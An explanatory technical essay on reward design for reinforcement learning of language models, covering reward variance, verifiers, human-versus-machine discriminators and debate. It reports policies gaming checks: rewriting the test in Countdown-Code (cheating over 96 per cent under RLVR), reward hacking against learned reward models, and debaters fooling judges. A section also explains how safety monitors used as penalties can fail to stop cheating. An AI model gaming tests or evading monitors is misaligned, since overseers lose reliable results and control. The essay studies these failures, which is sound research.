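To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the ground truth. They took UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with pairs of answers, and used ArmoRM to relabel which answer in each pair was preferred. They used about 33,000 prompts to train reward models and 8,284 to train the policy. The initial policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, fine-tuned on example answers.

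The training of five reward models differed only in the share of training pairs written by the policy itself, which ranged from 100 per cent down to zero. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves every ranking.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy-written pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
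| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies their variance by 100, so reward models must be put on a common scale to compare their variance fairly. Razin and colleagues divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 outputs to 500 prompts. The total variance is then about 1, and the reward variance is the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, that share is about a quarter. The rest comes from differences in average score between prompts, which a baseline subtracts.

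Training ran for six epochs with RLOO, a policy gradient method that uses the other samples' average reward as the baseline. The shrunken ArmoRM raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised it more than training on ArmoRM itself.

The next table shows how each property correlates with the gain in ground-truth reward after one epoch, for this experiment and three repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B. The combined measure averages the variance with accuracy on both kinds of pairs.

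| Setting | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |

Each correlation is computed from six reward models, so it must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The correlation for variance alone exceeds that threshold only for Pythia-2.8B. Variance predicts the rise in the training reward better, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98 across the four settings. The evidence that variance speeds up optimization is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves the resulting model.

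Most of the argument also depends on the sixth reward model, which was constructed to be perfectly accurate but trains the policy slowly. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rise together, so comparing them cannot show which of the two matters. The negative correlation for accuracy depends on including the sixth model.

The construction also suits RLOO, which doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation. GRPO does, which would largely undo a shrinkage that is uniform within a prompt. Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with public reward models, but not with this one.

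Dividing rewards by their standard deviation works poorly when the small differences between them are mostly error. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that two widely used image reward models, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, give almost the same score to different images for one prompt. Dividing by such a small standard deviation makes the policy optimize for spurious differences, so the score rises while the images get worse. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying all rewards by a constant didn't change their results.

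Six epochs is a short run, and with longer training on a learned reward model, the ground-truth reward levels off sooner than when training on ArmoRM and may then fall because of reward hacking. Training on the accurate models also moved the policy less from its starting point for a given level of ground-truth reward.

A second experiment used only public reward models, four in total. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was also the least accurate on the policies' outputs. With Pythia-1B, it produced the smallest ground-truth gain, 0.108, while GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance and produced the largest gain, 0.176. The best reward model changed from policy to policy, as the theory predicts, although for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct all four gains were between 0.091 and 0.099, within the error bars.

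### Earlier and later evidence

Before the theory appeared, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained T5 language models with reward models of varying accuracy and got the best results from moderately accurate ones. They attributed this to overfitting. Their "highly accurate" reward models were right at most 77 per cent of the time, and they graded the results with other reward models that were right 70 to 78 per cent of the time. The reward models that produced the best results gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones on relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards on factuality, so variance does not fully explain the paradox either.

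With ordinary training, stronger reward models often produce better policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applied one RLHF recipe with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest gave the best scores on ArenaHard, a chatbot benchmark. With the 7B reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench, the usual accuracy benchmark, did not always produce better policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes this mainly to differences in how easily a policy can hack each reward model.

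In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same Princeton group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between ranking accuracy and ground-truth gain was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. It stayed below 0.4 even when they excluded ranking errors that should do no harm, such as those among outputs scoring below the policy's average.

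They also found that rewards can become flat during training. A policy gradient raises an output's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage, so a common, mediocre output can gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one. In their demonstration, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre output. Nearly every sample then earns 0.8, and learning stalls. High reward variance at the start of training would not have revealed this problem. When a reward model wrongly gave the mediocre output −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

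Variance has also proved useful for choosing prompts. *p1* (2026) trained a model to write system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a question. On ten competition math problems, the gain in reward rose linearly with the variance across system prompts. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) applied a similar idea to direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers without sampling new ones. Training on the tenth of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance gave a 37.0 per cent win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, slightly above the peak of 36.5 per cent with all the data.

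How to train a reward model for higher variance is still an open question. Razin and colleagues suggest a loss that requires a larger margin between the better and worse answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) deals with unreliable rewards rather than flat ones. The variance in its title is the reward model's uncertainty about a single response. Penalizing that uncertainty appeared to make the choice among sampled responses more reliable. Under PPO, policies trained with the paper's reward models kept performing well, while two of the alternatives tested soon led to reward hacking.

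### Pass-or-fail verdicts

When the detector only passes or fails an output, one number determines the reward variance. If the policy passes with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. A group of G samples is uniform, and gives GRPO no signal, with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

The last column of the table gives the average number of samples needed to see at least one pass and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives it as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

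| Pass rate | Variance | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 64 | Samples until both outcomes appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | almost none | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 6% | almost none | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92% | 53% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 99% | 94% | 1,000 |

The same figures apply to high pass rates, so 0.99 behaves like 0.01.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for pass-or-fail rewards the GRPO update on a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times a direction, which points from the average failed answer toward the average passing one. The standard deviation is 0.33 when one answer in eight passes and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when four do, so a single pass gives about two-thirds of the largest possible multiplier. Without GRPO's division by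 the standard deviation, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared, and a single pass gives only 44 per cent of the maximum.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula for uniform groups to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems with 64 recorded attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. At a group size of eight, 44 per cent of groups would be uniform. Even at a group size of 64, 17 per cent would be. For 11 per cent of the problems, all the recorded attempts had the same outcome.

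*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 math problems on which all 512 attempts by a small model had the same outcome. When the model was trained only on these problems, the drift penalty dominated the update.

### Over-strict verifiers

Making a verifier stricter lowers p. Suppose 30 per cent of a policy's patches pass the public tests, but only 1 per cent pass the public tests, the hidden tests and a style check. Requiring all three raises the share of groups of eight in which every patch gets the same reward from 6 to 92 per cent, even if every rejection is justified.

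Changing the prompt can restore the training signal without changing the verifier. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports training a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school math. With a bare instruction, the model answered 0.08 per cent of questions correctly, so 99.4 per cent of groups of eight would have contained only wrong answers. A prompt with three worked examples raised its success rate to 18.3 per cent, and 80 per cent of groups then had a signal.

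A sloppier verifier also produces more mixed groups, but they don't help. Let q be the true success rate, and suppose the verifier accepts wrong answers at random with probability α and rejects correct ones at random with probability β. The pass rate is then

α + (1 − α − β) · q.

Only the second term depends on the policy, so the expected gradient is (1 − α − β) times that of a perfect verifier. With q = 0.01, α = 0.2 and β = 0, the share of uniform groups of eight falls from 92 to 15 per cent, but the expected gradient is a fifth weaker and about 95 per cent of the passes are false. If the errors follow a pattern, as they usually do, the policy can also learn to exploit them.

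Partial credit adds reward differences that reflect real progress, but it can also leave a policy at partial success. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could leave the policy satisfying only that one, while the strict reward taught it to satisfy both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit succeeded. When the policy almost never meets both constraints at the start, Shang and colleagues cite evidence for beginning with partial credit and switching to the strict reward later.

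### Monitors as penalties

A safety monitor reads a policy's output and flags misconduct, such as an attempt to cheat on a test. A developer can use it in training by subtracting a penalty λ from the task reward for each flagged output. If the monitor flags a share f of the outputs, the variance of the penalty is λ²f(1 − f), which is close to zero when the monitor flags almost all outputs or almost none.

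Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a coding task, four attempts pass the tests, and the monitor flags all eight. With λ = 1, the rewards are 0 for the four that pass and −1 for the four that fail. Subtracting the mean gives +0.5 and −0.5, the same values as without the monitor. The average penalty is large, but it doesn't change which attempts training favors. If the attempts that cheat most blatantly pass most often, training makes blatant cheating more likely even though the monitor caught every case.

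If a flag cancels the task reward instead of subtracting from it, all eight attempts earn zero, so the group contributes nothing and learning stalls. The stall is at least easy to notice, and training no longer rewards the cheating.

A monitor may almost never flag anything because the policy behaves well or because the monitor misses the misconduct. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the developer needs separate evidence, such as planted examples, to tell them apart. If the monitor flags 1 per cent of attempts, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no flag and get no training signal from it. When a group contains one flag and the task rewards are equal, the flagged attempt is strongly penalised, with a GRPO advantage of −2.65, while the others get +0.38.

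Plain policy gradient removes the last cases of misbehaviour more slowly than earlier ones. If a single logit controls how often the policy misbehaves, the rate f falls at about λf² once it is small. Going from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent then takes about ten times as long as going from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Real policies have many more parameters, but the penalty still acts only on misbehaviour that appears in a sample.

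A graded suspicion score can separate attempts that a flag treats alike, provided that the monitor orders them reliably.

### Discarding and replacing uniform groups

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, the best-known response to uniform groups. The trainer samples more prompts than it needs, drops those whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. This keeps the number of useful prompts per update constant, and *DAPO* reached the same accuracy in fewer steps with it.

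Those are learning steps, but *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that the number of sampling steps can be several times larger, for example five times. Bay and Yearick compared the methods in a simulation with 6,000 one-parameter policies. Dynamic sampling raised success fastest on the hardest quarter of the problems but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

Filtering selects prompts without improving the detector. If a verifier rejects nearly every response to every prompt, the trainer can search for a long time without filling a batch. Exact ties are rare with a learned reward model, so the developer must choose a minimum spread in rewards for keeping a prompt, and needs to know how much of the spread is noise.

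*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size also makes dynamic sampling drop hard prompts most often, so it gives harder prompts more samples. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages until a correct answer appears, and if none does, it inserts an earlier correct answer to the same prompt. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) and *LEEPS* (2026) try to avoid wasted samples by predicting which prompts will give mixed groups.

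Two papers argue that dynamic sampling can hurt learning, but neither argument is conclusive. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75 and was then lower with dynamic sampling than without it. The paper suggests that filtering may remove correct answers from a group, but *DAPO* keeps or discards whole groups. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard prompts, dynamic sampling increases the magnitude of the average advantage more for wrong answers than for right ones. Most wrong answers come from all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero, and filtering removes those zeros from the average. But within each remaining group, the positive and negative advantages still sum to zero.

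Uniform groups may not be the main reason that hard prompts stay unsolved. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often each prompt produced a mixed group of eight. Prompts that improved slowly produced an average of 2.14 mixed groups per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts. But 35 of the 156 slow prompts produced at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable prompt.

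Other methods try to learn from the all-wrong groups themselves. RL-ZVP, as described in *EP-GRPO* (2026), builds advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token. LENS penalizes wrong answers more when the policy was confident in them. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested both on two small Qwen models, and both scored close to the GRPO baseline. Two methods that train directly on a stronger model's solutions beat the baseline on image tasks but fell below it on text and video. The paper's own method did best in every comparison. It puts the stronger model's help into the prompt and has the policy write its own answers, which makes it more likely that some will pass the verifier.

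## Human-or-machine text discriminators as rewards

A discriminator that tells human text from machine text rewards a policy for resembling human writers, which may or may not improve its writing. This kind of reward can be flat or misleading. Suppose a policy writes four stories of 400, 500, 600 and 700 words, and readers like the 500-word story best. A discriminator that easily recognizes the policy's style gives every story 0.001, and the policy learns nothing. Another discriminator scores longer stories higher because human stories tend to be longer, and it gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. GRPO turns those scores into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so training makes the readers' favorite less likely and the longest story more likely. Using logits as rewards may fix the flat reward if the logits still differ in a meaningful way, but it doesn't fix the misleading one.

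### From SeqGAN to VARL

SeqGAN, a 2017 system by Lantao Yu and colleagues, applied GANs to text by using the discriminator's score as a reward and training the generator with a policy gradient. Later language GANs tried to make this training more stable. Recent methods, including the one in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use the same structure with large language models, mostly for tasks without a verifier.

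VARL (Damani et al.) is for tasks where a verifier can check only part of what the developer wants. In each training step, the policy generates eight answers to each of 128 prompts, and the verifier marks each answer as pass or fail. A feature map φ extracts the part of the answer that is given to the discriminator, a copy of a language model with a classification layer on top. The discriminator outputs the probability D that the extract came from the demonstrations. The reward is D if the answer passed the verifier and 0 if it failed.

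The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, but only on answers that pass the verifier. Otherwise it could do well by recognizing wrong answers, which the verifier already rejects. It trains alone for the first 20 steps. After that, half of the policy answers it trains on are sampled at random from the whole run, so that it can still recognize patterns from the policy's earlier answers.

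This correctness gate limits how often the discriminator can influence style during training, because it can compare the style of answers only in groups where at least two pass. In groups of eight, 96 per cent meet that condition if half of all answers pass, but only 19 per cent do if one in ten passes.

### Patches, stories and a test that the model can edit

The bug-fixing experiment used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a human fix. Human programmers usually change little, so Damani and colleagues measured style by counting the tokens that a fix inserts or deletes. They compared VARL with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in this case GRPO with the verifier alone. The model trained with RLVR learned to rewrite whole programs, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, about the same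 level as RLVR, and its edits stayed close in size to the human ones.

A policy trained on the discriminator alone also made small edits, but its accuracy did not improve. The size of an edit is easier to judge from the text than whether the edit works. Bug fixing suits a discriminator well because edit size, the most obvious difference between human and machine patches, is also what the developer wants to change. It varies between sampled patches, so the scores vary too.

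In the story experiment, a language model judge replaced the verifier and passed a story if it preferred that story to a human's for the same prompt. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent, according to a second, stronger judge. RLVR's win rate was slightly higher, but its stories were less varied. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about a tenth of the human stories, and 30 per cent were overwritten. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the policy to predict the human stories token by token, lowered the win rate, and its stories tended to become incoherent and repetitive.

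In the third task, Countdown-Code, the policy must reach a target number by arithmetic and return two files, its solution and the test that checks it. The policy can cheat by rewriting the test. VARL raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent, and the policy trained with it cheated about 1 per cent of the time. Policies trained with SFT and then RLVR cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Damani and colleagues argue that such a penalty works token by token, and that a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one.

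The demonstrations for this task came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, so the discriminator separated one model's output from another's. One in ten of the demonstrations cheated, which makes the 1 per cent figure surprising. If the policy cheated half the time, an ideal discriminator that saw only whether an answer cheats would give cheating answers 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and honest ones 0.64, which would discourage cheating. But if the policy cheated 1 per cent of the time, cheating answers would get 0.91 and honest ones 0.48, so the reward should push the cheating rate back up towards 10 per cent.

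Damani and colleagues saw the first half of this when cheating rose around step 30 and then fell. They suggest it fell because the discriminator had learned to label cheating as the policy's work. The theory doesn't explain why cheating then stayed near zero. Perhaps the policy's cheating looked different from o4-mini's, or the discriminator was slow to adjust after cheating became rare. Either way, the result depended on an imperfect discriminator and may not carry over to other tasks.

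Adding the two rewards worked about as well as multiplying them for bug fixing but clearly worse on Countdown-Code. Suppose the policy solves a fifth of the problems honestly, and the discriminator gives honest answers 0.5 and cheating answers 0.02. With added rewards, cheating earns 1.02 and an honest attempt earns 0.7 on average, while with multiplied rewards, cheating earns 0.02 and an honest attempt earns 0.1 on average.

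### Raw stories and summaries

In the story experiment, a small Gemini model first described each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, in at most three sentences each. The discriminator compared the descriptions of human stories with those of the policy's stories, without access to the stories themselves. Damani and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a discriminator that was given the full text, and changed nothing else.

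The full-text discriminator relied heavily on length. The policy's stories swung between long and short during training, and the judge passed fewer of them than it did in the run with summaries.

The swings are what one would expect from a discriminator that lags behind the policy. Suppose human stories average 600 words and the policy's average 450, both with a standard deviation of 100. An ideal discriminator that looks only at length has the logit

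z = 0.015 · (length − 525).

A 600-word story gets a probability of 0.75 and a 900-word story gets 0.996, although a human story of 900 words would be very unusual. The reward therefore pushes the policy well past 600 words. Once the policy's average reaches 750, a retrained discriminator has the opposite slope, with a logit of −0.015 · (length − 675), and 300 words score better than 600. If the discriminator kept up perfectly with the policy, its slope would shrink to zero as the policy's average approached the human average, and the policy would settle at 600. VARL's stock of older stories may have worsened the lag, because short stories from early in training keep teaching the discriminator that longer stories are more likely to be human.

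This reward was misleading rather than flat, since a flat reward would not have pushed the stories toward any particular length. But a shortcut like length can also flatten the reward for everything else. Once the discriminator can separate most human stories from the policy's by length alone, its cross-entropy loss is low, and learning about plot or character would lower it only slightly. Two stories of equal length then score nearly the same, even if one is much better. Standardizing the scores would not help, because most of the spread it enlarges comes from length.

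Summaries partly address both problems. They hide length, at least roughly, and make the discriminator's task harder. Summarizing two sets of stories in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart, because any difference between the summaries must come from a difference between the stories. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the summaries is therefore at most that between the full texts, so a discriminator's probabilities are less likely to saturate when it is given summaries.

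Hiding length may not have caused all of the improvement. The instructions to the Gemini model also asked it to evaluate the stories, for example by pointing out plot holes, judging originality and commenting on repetition, so the discriminator received assessments of quality that a full text does not state. The same Gemini model was also the judge during training, so its descriptions may have emphasized qualities that it tended to score highly, though the final win rates came from GPT-5.5, which limits this concern. Two more runs would help to separate these explanations, one with full texts cut to equal length and one with purely factual summaries.

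The feature map also limits what the policy can learn. If two stories produce the same summary, the discriminator cannot score one higher than the other, so its reward does not push the policy towards human sentences or word choice. The evaluation would mostly miss this gap, because Damani and colleagues measured human likeness with 15 categories, including tone, pacing, plot structure and originality, and several of these are close to what the summaries describe. Their results show that VARL's stories resemble human stories in outline, but provide much less evidence about the prose.

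The choice of φ was simpler in the other two tasks. For bug fixing, φ removed the policy's written reasoning, because the human fixes included none and a discriminator could have told the two apart by that alone. For Countdown-Code, φ kept only the two files. Damani and colleagues say that VARL does not strictly need a feature map, and describe the map as a way for the developer to add task knowledge. The developer does have to know in advance which differences are irrelevant.

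### What text detectors pick up

Discriminators can also use shortcuts other than length. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, reduced about 45,000 human and machine texts to 14 simple statistics, such as sentence length and the share of punctuation marks. Although these statistics don't capture what a text means, a logistic regression on them distinguished human from machine writing with 92 per cent accuracy. The two most reliable statistics were lexical diversity, which measures how rarely a text repeats its words, and entropy, which measures how evenly it uses them. Machine texts scored higher on both, by about two standard deviations for diversity and one for entropy.

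Length contributed little to accuracy, which fell only from 91.7 to 91.0 per cent without the two features that count words and sentences. Accuracy also stayed above 90 per cent when Shan and colleagues compared only texts of similar length. Cutting every story to the same number of words would have removed the shortcut that VARL's discriminator used, but the stories would probably still have been easy to tell apart by other means.

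The classifier is still not a good source of reward, because it would favor whichever draft repeats its words most, and readers are unlikely to prefer that draft. It is accurate because human and machine text differ on average in vocabulary, but that difference is not evidence that the better of two drafts by one model has the less varied vocabulary.

The useful features also change with the kind of text and the model. Word count was among the strongest features for scientific abstracts and one of the weakest for stories. The classifier's accuracy was above 92 per cent for most of the open models, but 79 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, which it identified by a different mix of features. Its accuracy was 82 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash and 79 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. A fixed detector could therefore give a flat reward for one policy and an informative or misleading reward for another.

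Training can make a policy's text easier to detect. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, compared versions of Llama-7B before and after RLHF. The trained versions wrote better answers, but they were also longer, more repetitive and easier for detectors to recognize. If the same happens while a text detector supplies part of the reward, the preference reward will push the policy further toward text that the detector always rejects, and the detector will contribute less to the training signal over time.

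GPTZero, the trained detector in that study, did poorly on short answers and on answers that mixed prose with code. On such text, wrong scores are a bigger concern than flat ones. Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a language model's statistics and needs no labeled examples, did better on these answers.

The two studies also suggest that detectors go out of date. Llama-7B became more repetitive with RLHF, whereas the newer models that Shan and colleagues tested vary their words more than people do. The studies measured repetition differently, which may explain part of the contrast. But a detector trained to treat repetition as a sign of machine writing would reward a newer policy for varying its vocabulary even more, moving it further from human writing. Policies can also learn to score well on any fixed detector without writing better.

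### A discriminator that never changes

Retraining keeps a discriminator up to date, but it also caused the lag that produced those swings in length. *AAPA* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by keeping its discriminator fixed. The discriminator compares the policy's answer with a stored answer to the same prompt from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, so it measures resemblance to a teacher rather than to people. It is adapted from POLAR, a reward model that estimates how likely two answers are to come from the same policy.

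A fixed discriminator invites the kind of drift reported in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, where a student that kept training against a frozen discriminator stopped resembling its teacher. AAPA guards against this through the shape of its signal. The discriminator's raw score goes through a sigmoid to give a probability p, and the training coefficient is

1 − 8(p − 0.5)², which equals 8p(1 − p) − 1.

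The coefficient is highest, at 1, when p is one half and the discriminator cannot separate the two answers, and it falls to −1 as p approaches 0 or 1. The policy therefore gains nothing by pushing the score past the point of a match, whereas the length-based discriminator rewarded it for doing so.

However, the formula does not prevent saturation. If four answers had raw scores of −10, −9, −8 and −6, like the drafts discussed earlier, their coefficients would be −0.9996, −0.9990, −0.9973 and −0.9803. Their spread is about eight times that of the raw probabilities, but they are still almost equal. The coefficient is also flat at its peak, but this does no harm there.

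Adding AAPA to GRPO raised the average score on two instruction-following benchmarks from 74.1 to 79.6 for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 86.9 to 88.2 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The abstract reports larger gains, 5.77 and 3.75 points, but these compare a policy that had SFT first with a GRPO policy that did not. When both had SFT, the gains were 2.5 and 0.9 points.

The result depended heavily on how the discriminator's score was used in training. In an experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter base model, GRPO on the verifier's pass-or-fail reward scored 76.3. Adding the discriminator's raw output to that reward lowered the result to 68.5, and adding the transformed coefficient lowered it to 73.1. Only using the discriminator's score in a separate loss term with a small weight beat the verifier alone, scoring 78.9.

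Qian and colleagues conclude that the discriminator's signal should stay separate from the task reward. One likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges even trivial differences. When all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, the only differences in the combined reward come from the discriminator. VARL largely avoids this problem because it omits that division and its gate gives zero to every failing answer.

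The discriminator may have supplied little beyond a target length. As a control, Qian and colleagues replaced it with two signals based only on the length of the answer. On IFEval, one of the instruction-following benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 87.1 with plain GRPO, 88.5 with the discriminator, and 88.2 and 89.7 with the two length signals, so length alone did about as well as the discriminator or better. Results on other benchmarks were mixed, and Qian and colleagues take the control as evidence that length alone does not consistently reproduce the gains.

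The fixed discriminator also did little to prevent reward hacking. When Qian and colleagues replaced the verifier with a learned reward model, the small model's instruction-following score fell from 56.6 before training to 16.7 after two-thirds of an epoch. With AAPA, it fell to 19.6.

### Graded scores in place of a binary verdict

Most text detectors learn from two labels, human and machine, and cross-entropy training drives their scores towards 0 and 1. Training on degrees of AI editing pushes scores less strongly towards those extremes. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that estimates how heavily an AI has edited a text. The researchers had language models edit human texts using 303 instructions, such as fixing mistakes or adding detail, and measured how far each result had moved from the original. They then trained the detector to predict that distance from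 the edited text alone.

On a set of human texts that language models had polished to varying degrees, the binary detector from the same company, Pangram, scored nearly every text close to 0 or close to 1, while the scores of EditLens, the graded detector, rose gradually with the amount of polishing. Pangram's saturated scores still retained some of the ordering, as the theory of logits suggests they might. The best threshold for separating purely human texts from all others was 0.001, and the best for separating fully machine-written texts from all others was 0.998. Using both thresholds, Pangram sorted texts into human, edited and machine-written with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for EditLens.

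Thai and colleagues built EditLens to help schools and publishers decide how much AI assistance to allow, and they tested it as a detector, not as a source of reward. Its usefulness for training has to be inferred from its scores, and the evidence is mixed for a policy that writes from scratch. Such a policy's text is fully machine-written, so it sits at the top of the scale. The score rose by 0.38 on average when language models edited human texts, but changed by only −0.05 when they edited text that was already machine-written. Individual texts may have changed by more than that average, but it suggests that different machine versions of a story would often score about the same.

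When human experts revised machine-written text, the detector's score fell by 0.33 on average, and it fell for 89 per cent of the documents. So the detector can distinguish between some texts that began as machine output. A policy gradient can use this only if the policy sometimes writes drafts with the features that human revision introduces.

EditLens's score runs from machine-written through heavily edited and lightly edited to human text, but a policy rewarded for lowering that score might learn the features of edited prose without coming closer to unedited human writing. Shan and colleagues found that edited text is not a simple midpoint between machine-written and human text. Machine-written text had higher lexical diversity and entropy than human text, whereas editing raised diversity only slightly and lowered entropy.

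Their separate test of EditLens also found that the score depended on which model edited the text. The version they used placed 40 per cent of the texts edited by Llama-3.3-70B in the machine-written range, but only 12 per cent of those edited by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama may have made heavier edits. If it didn't, part of the score reflects the editing model's style rather than how much it changed the text.

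A graded detector fits better when the policy edits human text and the developer wants light edits, because its scores would then cover the middle of the range, where they vary most. But in that setting the developer usually has the original text and can measure the distance between the two versions directly, as Thai and colleagues did to create their training labels. The detector's score would be a noisier substitute for that distance.

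*MixDetect* (2026) scores the extent of AI editing word by word. Its totals for whole texts have rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 with EditLens, so as a single reward it would probably have the same limits. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but word-level scores could direct the update to the passages that look most machine-written. They would also make shortcuts easier to learn. Shan and colleagues found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, so a policy could raise its reward just by dropping that word.

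## Debate judges and critics

Unlike a text discriminator, a debate judge scores an answer after another model has argued about it. The reward therefore depends on the judge, the debate rules and an opponent that is usually training too, and any of these can make it flat.

### One verdict, two rewards

In Irving and colleagues' debate game, each player states an answer before arguing, and both may state the same one. If one player's reward is r, the other's is 1 − r. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave the players different roles in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is RLHF with a language model in place of the human judge.) A solver answers a math problem, a critic comments on the answer, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. The solver receives r and the critic receives 1 − r.

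Over any set of debates the two players' rewards have the same variance, but the players don't learn from the same part of it. If y is the solver's answer, the variance splits into

Var(r) = Var( E[r | y] ) + E[ Var(r | y) ].

The solver learns from Var(E[r | y]), which measures how much the average verdict differs from one answer to another. E[Var(r | y)] measures how much verdicts on the same answer differ, because of the critique or by chance, and the critic learns from the part that its critiques cause. Accordingly, Kenton and colleagues draw several answers with one critique each to train the solver, and several critiques of one answer to train the critic.

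A perfect judge accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, whatever the critic writes. The solver gets the same reward as it would from an answer key, but the critic gets no training signal, because every critique of a given answer gets the same reward. This does no harm, since a perfect judge needs no critic. A critic can learn only if its arguments sometimes change the verdict, but its reward, 1 − r, is the same whether it corrected the judge or misled it.

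### Assigned sides and chosen answers

Now suppose the trainer assigns the sides of a yes-or-no question, the true answer is yes, and the judge is perfect. A player told to argue "no" writes eight cases and loses every time, so all its advantages are zero. A player told to argue "yes" wins all eight times, so its advantages are zero too. Putting both sides into one group would create advantages of +1 and −1, but these would depend only on the assigned side, so the update would still average to zero over many samples.

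If the judge is nearly perfect, the false side still gets a signal, but an unwelcome one, because it comes entirely from arguments that fooled the judge. If the false side wins 5 per cent of its debates, for example, about a third of its groups of eight contain a win, and a lone winner gets a GRPO advantage of +2.65.

Assigning debaters sides can still help when the judge has a lot to learn from them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate with this training. According to Kenton and colleagues, its debaters answered two-choice reading questions and had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

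Irving and colleagues preferred to let players choose their answers, partly to avoid training models explicitly for deception, but they assigned sides in their one experiment to test whether honesty wins. The judge was an image classifier that identified a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest player and a liar committed to their labels and took turns revealing pixels, the honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the images, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine false labels worked best. Both players used tree search instead of training, so the experiment shows how well they can play against a fixed judge, not how well they would learn. The player whose label had the higher logit won. As a training reward, that rule would have discarded the difference between the two logits, leaving a player that always loses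 with nothing to learn from.

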